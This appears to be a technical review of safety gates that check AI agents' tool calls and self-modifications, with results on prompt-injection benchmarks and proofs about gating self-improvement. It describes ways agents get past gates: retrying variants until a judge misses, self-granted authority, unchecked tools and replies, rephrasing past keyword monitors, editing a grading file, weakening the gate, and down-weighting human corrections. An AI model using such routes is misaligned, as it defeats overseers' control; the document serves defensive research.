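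These tests used short descriptions of tasks and attacks, not complete tool calls with their context, so the error rates may differ in practice.

### How a refusal changes the agent's next calls

Error rates measured on a fixed set of calls may not hold once a gate is running, because the agent reacts to refusals. Ray shows this with two imaginary systems and a judge that cannot tell good calls from bad. In both systems, the first call is a violation half the time, and if the gate allows that call, the next one is harmless. Recordings made without a gate therefore look the same for both systems.

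If no violation is acceptable, the gate has to block the first call. In one system, the agent then gives up, so the gate blocks an average of 0.5 compliant calls. In the other, the agent proposes a new call, which is again a violation half the time. The gate must block that call too, which doubles the average to 1. Analyzing the recordings could not have revealed this difference.

An agent can also get past a gate by retrying. If a judge misses 10% of violations and the agent tries five different versions of a forbidden call, at least one gets through 41% of the time, assuming the misses are independent.

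Ray then ran a small agent on 949 AgentDojo episodes with no gate and with two gates, whose judges had 7 billion and 3 billion parameters:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks, but only by blocking most calls. In a separate run of 389 matched episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate and 5 only with it. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to agents that changed course after a refusal. Some may be due to chance, since Ray's results without a gate also varied slightly between runs.

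In live runs, Gemma 2 9B, the reference judge in the fixed tests, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three settings Ray tried. On the banking tasks, it blocked up to 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

A gate can also perform better in live use than in tests on recorded runs. Yu and colleagues checked their airline rules against successful runs recorded without a gate. The rules would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings, mostly for lack of a fresh confirmation from the customer. A live agent can ask for the confirmation and try again. With the gate running, the agent completed 47.6% of airline tasks, compared with 39.2% without it.

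### Violations that no single call commits

Tool calls that each look harmless alone can break a rule in combination. In one of Kekatos and colleagues' scenarios, the agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the description in the cargo list to mention ammunition. It then sends the aircraft across. Each step can be lawful, but an aircraft carrying ammunition may not cross under a medical marking.

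The gate uses three monitors. One tracks where things are and where data can travel, another tracks the order and timing of events, and the third reads text such as the cargo description. The gate tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world, runs the monitors on the result, and carries out the call only if they allow it. It can therefore stop the crossing before it happens.

Each monitor returns one of four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated or violated. The "presumably" verdicts mark judgments that rest on a rule of thumb, such as flagging a suspicious word in a text. The worst verdict determines the overall result. A rule can also have conditions for when it applies, which keeps it from refusing every lawful crossing. The marking rule, for example, applies only once the aircraft is beyond friendly airspace. Adding such a condition can remove refusals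 but never create one.

Seven of nine scripted attacks still succeeded with any one monitor, and three succeeded with the best pair. All three monitors together stopped every attack and refused none of nine legitimate runs, provided the gate also blocked presumed violations. A gate that judged each call without memory let six attacks through and interfered with three legitimate runs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the need for all three monitors, because the text monitor also identifies the protected records that the other two look for.

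Kekatos and colleagues then ran 400 episodes in which a simple program had to deliver a casualty's record as fast as possible but was not given the sharing rules. The gate cut the share of episodes that reached a forbidden state from 77.0% to zero. It blocked at least one call in 308 episodes, and 80.5% of those still ended in a permitted delivery. In the other 60, no permitted facility was reachable, so the overall delivery rate fell from 100% to 85%.

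In 248 of these 308 episodes, the first refused call broke two rules at once, one about the destination and one about prior authority. One refusal stopped both violations. The program then corrected the destination, and its next attempt broke only the authority rule. The simultaneous violations therefore led to some extra calls but did not reduce safety.

The program always responded sensibly to the reason for a refusal, but a language model may not. In a small test with a language model under attack, 6 of 12 episodes reached a forbidden state without the gate and none of 12 did with it. The text monitor only checks for a list of suspicious words, so an attacker could get past it by rephrasing.

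### Letting the strictest verdict win

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to systems in which several agents work together. Each check can allow a call, send the agent feedback, ask the user for confirmation or block the call, and the strictest response applies. In one test, a request about a single student's quiz grew into a request for every student's records. The check inside the agent and the checks on message format and routing allowed it, but a check on the agent's assigned role blocked it.

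*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate called FORGE, in which a rule that denies a call overrides any rule that allows it. FORGE also records which messages and files may have influenced each call, so it can block an external email that draws on both an untrusted document and a confidential file but allow an email that draws on only one of them.

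If a gate applies the strictest verdict from its checks, the result doesn't depend on the order of the checks or on how many policies a call breaks, and adding a check can never let more calls through. But the gate inherits the false alarms of every check. When two checks require confirmation for different reasons, the gate should show the user both, since someone who approves a payment's amount may not have noticed the recipient.

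The table gives results without and with each gate. The tests are too different for a ranking.

| Gate and test | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Kekatos and colleagues, simulated evacuation | 77.0% → 0% | 100% → 85.0% |
| Yu and colleagues, airline customer service | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues, retail customer service | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
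| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Kachuee and colleagues, six benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.1% → 4.8% | no clear loss |

Yu and colleagues report violations as a share of the calls that changed a booking, an order or other data. On the airline tasks, the number of such calls also fell, from 353 to 116, because the gate refused so many. The increase in completed airline tasks was not statistically significant for single attempts, but it was for succeeding two, three or four times in a row. Just over half of the 40 remaining retail violations were of two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, so the gate could not enforce them.

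FORGE also raised task success in customer service, from 74.7% to 81.5% for airlines and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. A wrong cancellation would have failed the task anyway, and blocking it gives the agent a chance to correct itself. But on AgentDojo, many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on something it has read, such as paying a bill from a file, and attacks also try to make the agent act on what it reads. FORGE lowered the task completion rate there by about 21 percentage points, and Yu and colleagues report losses of up to 76 points in one group of tasks.

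Kachuee and colleagues also tested parts of their system separately. The checks inside each agent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27.1% to 7.8%, and adding the checks on roles and message content reduced it to 5.1%. The checks on format, routing and capabilities alone reduced it only to 26.4%. With two other language models, the full system reduced successful attacks by 86.3% and 71.5%.

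### Ways round a gate

Complete mediation is easy to get wrong. Kekatos and colleagues found that three of the five tools that could place a record skipped the location check, so an agent that could not send a record to a forbidden system could still create a copy there. They fixed the three tools and added a test that tries to put a record in a forbidden system with every tool that can place one.

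The agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record and then release it. The gate now tracks who issued each authority and ignores any that the agent issued.

FORGE's guarantee likewise requires complete mediation, as well as an accurate record of events. On AgentDojo, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final reply to the user, which the gate didn't check. The guarantee also excludes any policy that lets the agent change the gate or the policy itself.

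## Gates on changes an agent makes to itself

A gate can also check the changes that an agent proposes to its own parameters, prompts or tools. If the gate wrongly accepts a change, the changed agent takes every later action and proposes the next change, whereas wrongly allowing one email leaves both the agent and the gate as they were. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) notes that engineers can often restore an earlier version but may not recover the resources spent in the meantime.

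Gates commonly fall back on rejecting a change when the current version is safe. If the current version is unsafe, rejecting a repair leaves the fault in place.

### Finite risk and endless improvement

Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the *n*th proposal if the proposal is harmful, and *t*ₙ the probability if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δₙ to be finite and the sum of the *t*ₙ to be infinite. The first condition leaves some chance that the gate never accepts a harmful change, and the second means it never stops accepting safe ones.

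Any fixed false acceptance rate fails the first condition, because small risks add up over a long run. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time.

Scrivens proves that a classifier usually cannot do this and still meet the second condition. A classifier here is a gate that computes some features of a change and accepts it if they fall in a chosen set. The proof has three steps:

1. Let ℓ be how many times as common a set of features is among safe proposals as among harmful ones. Then *t*ₙ is the average over harmful proposals of ℓ for those the gate accepts and 0 for the rest.
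2. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, gives *t*ₙ ≤ *C*δₙ^β. Here β = 1 − 1/α, and *C* is the average of ℓ^α over harmful proposals, raised to the power 1/α. Any α above 1 will do if it makes *C* finite.
3. If δₙ is at most *c*/*n*^*p* with *p* above 1, the bound on *t*ₙ shrinks like 1/*n*^(*p*β). The sum of these bounds is finite when *p*β is above 1, which requires α to be above *p*/(*p* − 1).

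For example, suppose a feature follows a normal distribution for both safe and harmful changes, with means one standard deviation apart. Let δₙ be 0.05/[*n*(*n* + 1)], so the total risk is 5%. With α = 3, *C* is about 2.72 and β is 2/3.

| Proposal | Harmful changes accepted | Safe changes accepted: bound | Safe changes accepted: best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 23% | 17% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
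| 100th | 0.0005% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 0.004% | 0.0008% |

Even if every proposal were safe and the run never ended, the best classifier would accept an average of only about 0.6 changes.

If the number of proposals is known in advance, the best plan is to give each an equal share of the risk. With a total risk of 5%, the classifier can then accept an average of 1.9 safe changes if there are 1,000 proposals, and 7.6 if there are a million. Scrivens calculates 87 for a million proposals with a total risk of 1. That is a high level of risk, since the gate would accept at least one harmful change with probability 63% if every proposal were harmful.

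The proof assumes the two distributions stay fixed, although an accepted change can alter what the agent proposes next. An extension lets them vary if *C* stays bounded. Scrivens says this requires *p* to be above α, but step 3 needs only *p* above α/(α − 1), which lowers the threshold in the example from 3 to 1.5. The main proof also does not cover some very slow schedules, such as δₙ = 1/(*n* ln² *n*), for which a classifier may meet both conditions. The limit for a known number of proposals still applies to these schedules.

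### Collecting more evidence for later changes

These limits assume that the gate has no better evidence about the thousandth change than about the first. Wu and colleagues describe a gate that tests each candidate against the current version on fresh data. Under one of their schedules, the *k*th test wrongly accepts a change with probability at most 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)], as in the example above. By the union bound, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%. The tests need not be independent, so accepted changes may influence later proposals, but each test must be valid given everything that came before it.

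A stricter test misses more improvements if the amount of data stays the same. With at most 512 observations, one test detected a small improvement 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. More data can make up for this. For an improvement of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a formula from Wu and colleagues shows that about 2,400 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of detecting it on the first attempt, and about 6,300 on the thousandth.

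This guarantee covers an average score. Wu and colleagues state that it does not bound rare catastrophic losses, so it cannot enforce a hard constraint.

### Verifying a region around a safe version

Scrivens instead proves that every version close to a known safe one is also safe. Suppose a robot controller keeps at least a distance *m* from every obstacle in a fixed set of test scenarios, and changing its parameters by a distance *d* moves its path by at most *Ld*. Any change smaller than *r* = *m*/*L* then keeps the robot clear in those scenarios. The gate only has to measure the size of the change, and its false acceptance rate is zero.

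This result and the limit on classifiers are compatible only if the two gates receive different information. The limit assumes that any set of features found in some safe changes is also found in some harmful ones. The ball of radius *r* violates this assumption because it contains safe changes and no harmful ones. A classifier with access to every parameter could accept only changes inside the ball. The limit therefore applies only to gates that classify changes from a summary in which safe and harmful ones overlap.

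Trained classifiers may not find such a region. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on a controller with 240 parameters, and all failed, including some that were given every parameter. The ball gate accepted 500 of 500 changes without an error, but those changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones in the classifier tests. The changes in the classifier tests had less than a one-in-a-million chance of falling inside the ball. The number of accepted changes is also a poor measure of improvement, since a directed search inside one ball improved performance by only 3%.

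To go further, the gate can verify the best version found so far and draw a new ball around it. In a test with a simulated arm and obstacles, the margin *m* fell from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten rounds. In one of five runs, the gate accepted 6 harmful changes in 400 checks. The proof does not rule out such errors, because Scrivens estimated *L* from samples and the true value may have been higher.

The guarantee also covers only the chosen tests. Scrivens fine-tuned a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, using ten prompts as the safety test, and the model passed all 42 full checks. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks, and its final version failed too.

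### The Two-Gate rule

A change can also look like an improvement by chance. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, accept a change only if it passes two gates:

- **Validation.** The error rate on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity.** The new version must choose its prediction rule from a fixed family whose capacity is at most *K*. Their measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

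The cap makes it possible to calculate a bound, ε, on the gap between validation error and true error. With high probability, this bound holds for every rule in the family at once. When it does, the new version's true error is at most its validation error plus ε, and the old version's is at least its validation error minus ε, so the true error must fall by at least τ. For example, if ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, a fall in validation error from 20% to 15% means that the true error was at least 18% and is now at most 17%.

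Without the capacity gate, an agent can keep trying changes until one scores well by luck. If the correct labels are coin flips and there are 100 validation examples, the best of 1,000 random guessers will get about 66 right, an apparent error of 34%, although its true error is still 50%. Without the validation gate, the agent could accept any rule in the family, including one that raises the error from 20% to 40%.

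The rule also limits the number of accepted changes. If the error starts at 20% and the lowest error achievable within the family is 5%, the agent can accept at most 15 changes that each reduce the error by one percentage point. The rule therefore fails Scrivens's requirement of endless acceptance, although stopping near the lowest achievable error is not a defect.

### Permissions that learning cannot change

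*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change freely but keeps its permissions outside everything it learns. The agent's weights, memory and skills influence only which actions it proposes. A separate gate works out each action's effect, such as which file it would write, and compares it with the permissions. Only the operator can widen the permissions, by signing the change. Each time the system starts, it recomputes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that reveals any alteration.

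Their theorem bounds the probability that the agent ever exceeds its permissions in *n* checks by the sum of three terms:

- the probability that the gate misjudges an effect at least once;
- the probability that a software flaw lets an action bypass the gate;
- the probability that someone replaces the permissions without changing the fingerprint, or forges the operator's signature.

Qin and colleagues say that the bound does not depend on how wrong the agent's learned rules are. This is true only if the first term holds for every sequence of proposals. As with the judges of tool calls, an error rate measured in advance may not hold, because the agent could learn which effects the gate misjudges.

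Qin and colleagues tested the gate with 32 disguised attempts at actions such as reading a secret or editing the file that grades the agent. A gate that checked names let 75% through, one that worked out file paths in advance let 25% through, and one that also tracked the files opened at run time let none through. These attacks were designed by hand, so the last result does not measure how often an agent that looks for new attacks would succeed. They acknowledge that they have no sound verifier for unrestricted actions.

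### When failures combine

The table shows how the four guarantees deal with joint failures.

| Guarantee | Two conditions fail in one change | Two harmless changes are harmful together | A change weakens the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified ball | covered if the margin includes both | covered if distance is measured from the verified version | excluded |
| Statistical tests | only the average score is covered | covered for the average score | excluded |
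| Two-Gate rule | only the average error is covered | covered for the average error if the cap applies to all combinations | excluded |
| Frozen permissions | covered | covered if the gate recognizes the combined effect | excluded for learned parts |

When a change must preserve several conditions, the ball gate can calculate a radius for each and use the smallest. For example, if two conditions have margins of 0.3 and 0.1 and *L* values of 10 and 2, the radii are 0.03 and 0.05, so any change smaller than 0.03 preserves both conditions.

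A change can lower the average error rate while making violations of one constraint more common. Suppose the Two-Gate rule's error rate counts violations of constraints A and B, which never occur together. If a change cuts violations of A from 10% to 3% and raises violations of B from 1% to 3%, the total falls by 5 points. That is enough to pass the validation gate in the earlier example, even though violations of B have tripled.

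**Harmless changes that are harmful together.** Suppose the ball's radius is 1, and the agent moves one parameter by 0.8 and then another by 0.8. Either change alone would keep the agent inside the ball, but together they move it 1.13 from the verified version. The gate catches this only if it measures the total distance from that version. Scrivens also calculates a separate radius for each group of parameters, up to 37 times larger than the radius for the whole network. Each of these radii is valid only if the other groups stay fixed. If two groups each change by their full radius, the robot's path could move by up to twice the margin.

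The Two-Gate proofs cover one type of change at a time. Wang and colleagues warn that harmless changes of different types can together produce unlimited capacity, so the cap has to apply to everything the agent could reach. Capping each version separately isn't enough, because a family with only one rule has zero capacity, but all such families together contain every possible rule.

Frozen permissions have a similar gap. An agent may have permission to read a secret and to send data over the network, but not to send the secret. Qin and colleagues cover this case by assuming that the gate detects every such interaction when it checks a combined program. If the agent performs the two steps separately, the gate also needs a record of the first. None of the 32 attacks tested a forbidden combination of permitted effects.

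The same problem arises when an agent edits its harness (the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model). *SafeEvolve* (2026) changes one component at a time and tests the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, so engineers can attribute any difference to that change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points out that in other systems a single update may alter several components, and treating it as one unit can hide which alteration matters.

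**Changes that weaken the gate.** Suppose a gate accepts 0.1% of harmful changes, and one accepted change raises that rate to 10%. The chance of accepting at least one of the next 100 harmful proposals then rises from about 10% to more than 99.99%. All four guarantees exclude this case by assuming the agent cannot alter its gate. Wang and colleagues would allow changes to the gate that provably preserve the capacity cap, but say they have not fully solved the problem of protecting the gate itself.

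Systems that edit their own harness use similar protections. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps all its safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) lets the agent edit its evaluator, but only when the evaluator's results differ from those of a real-world check.

An agent's change to itself can also make later correction less effective without changing the gate. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections, and gradually reduces the weight of the corrections to almost zero. The agent still performs well, so a gate that tests only its current behaviour would accept each of these changes.
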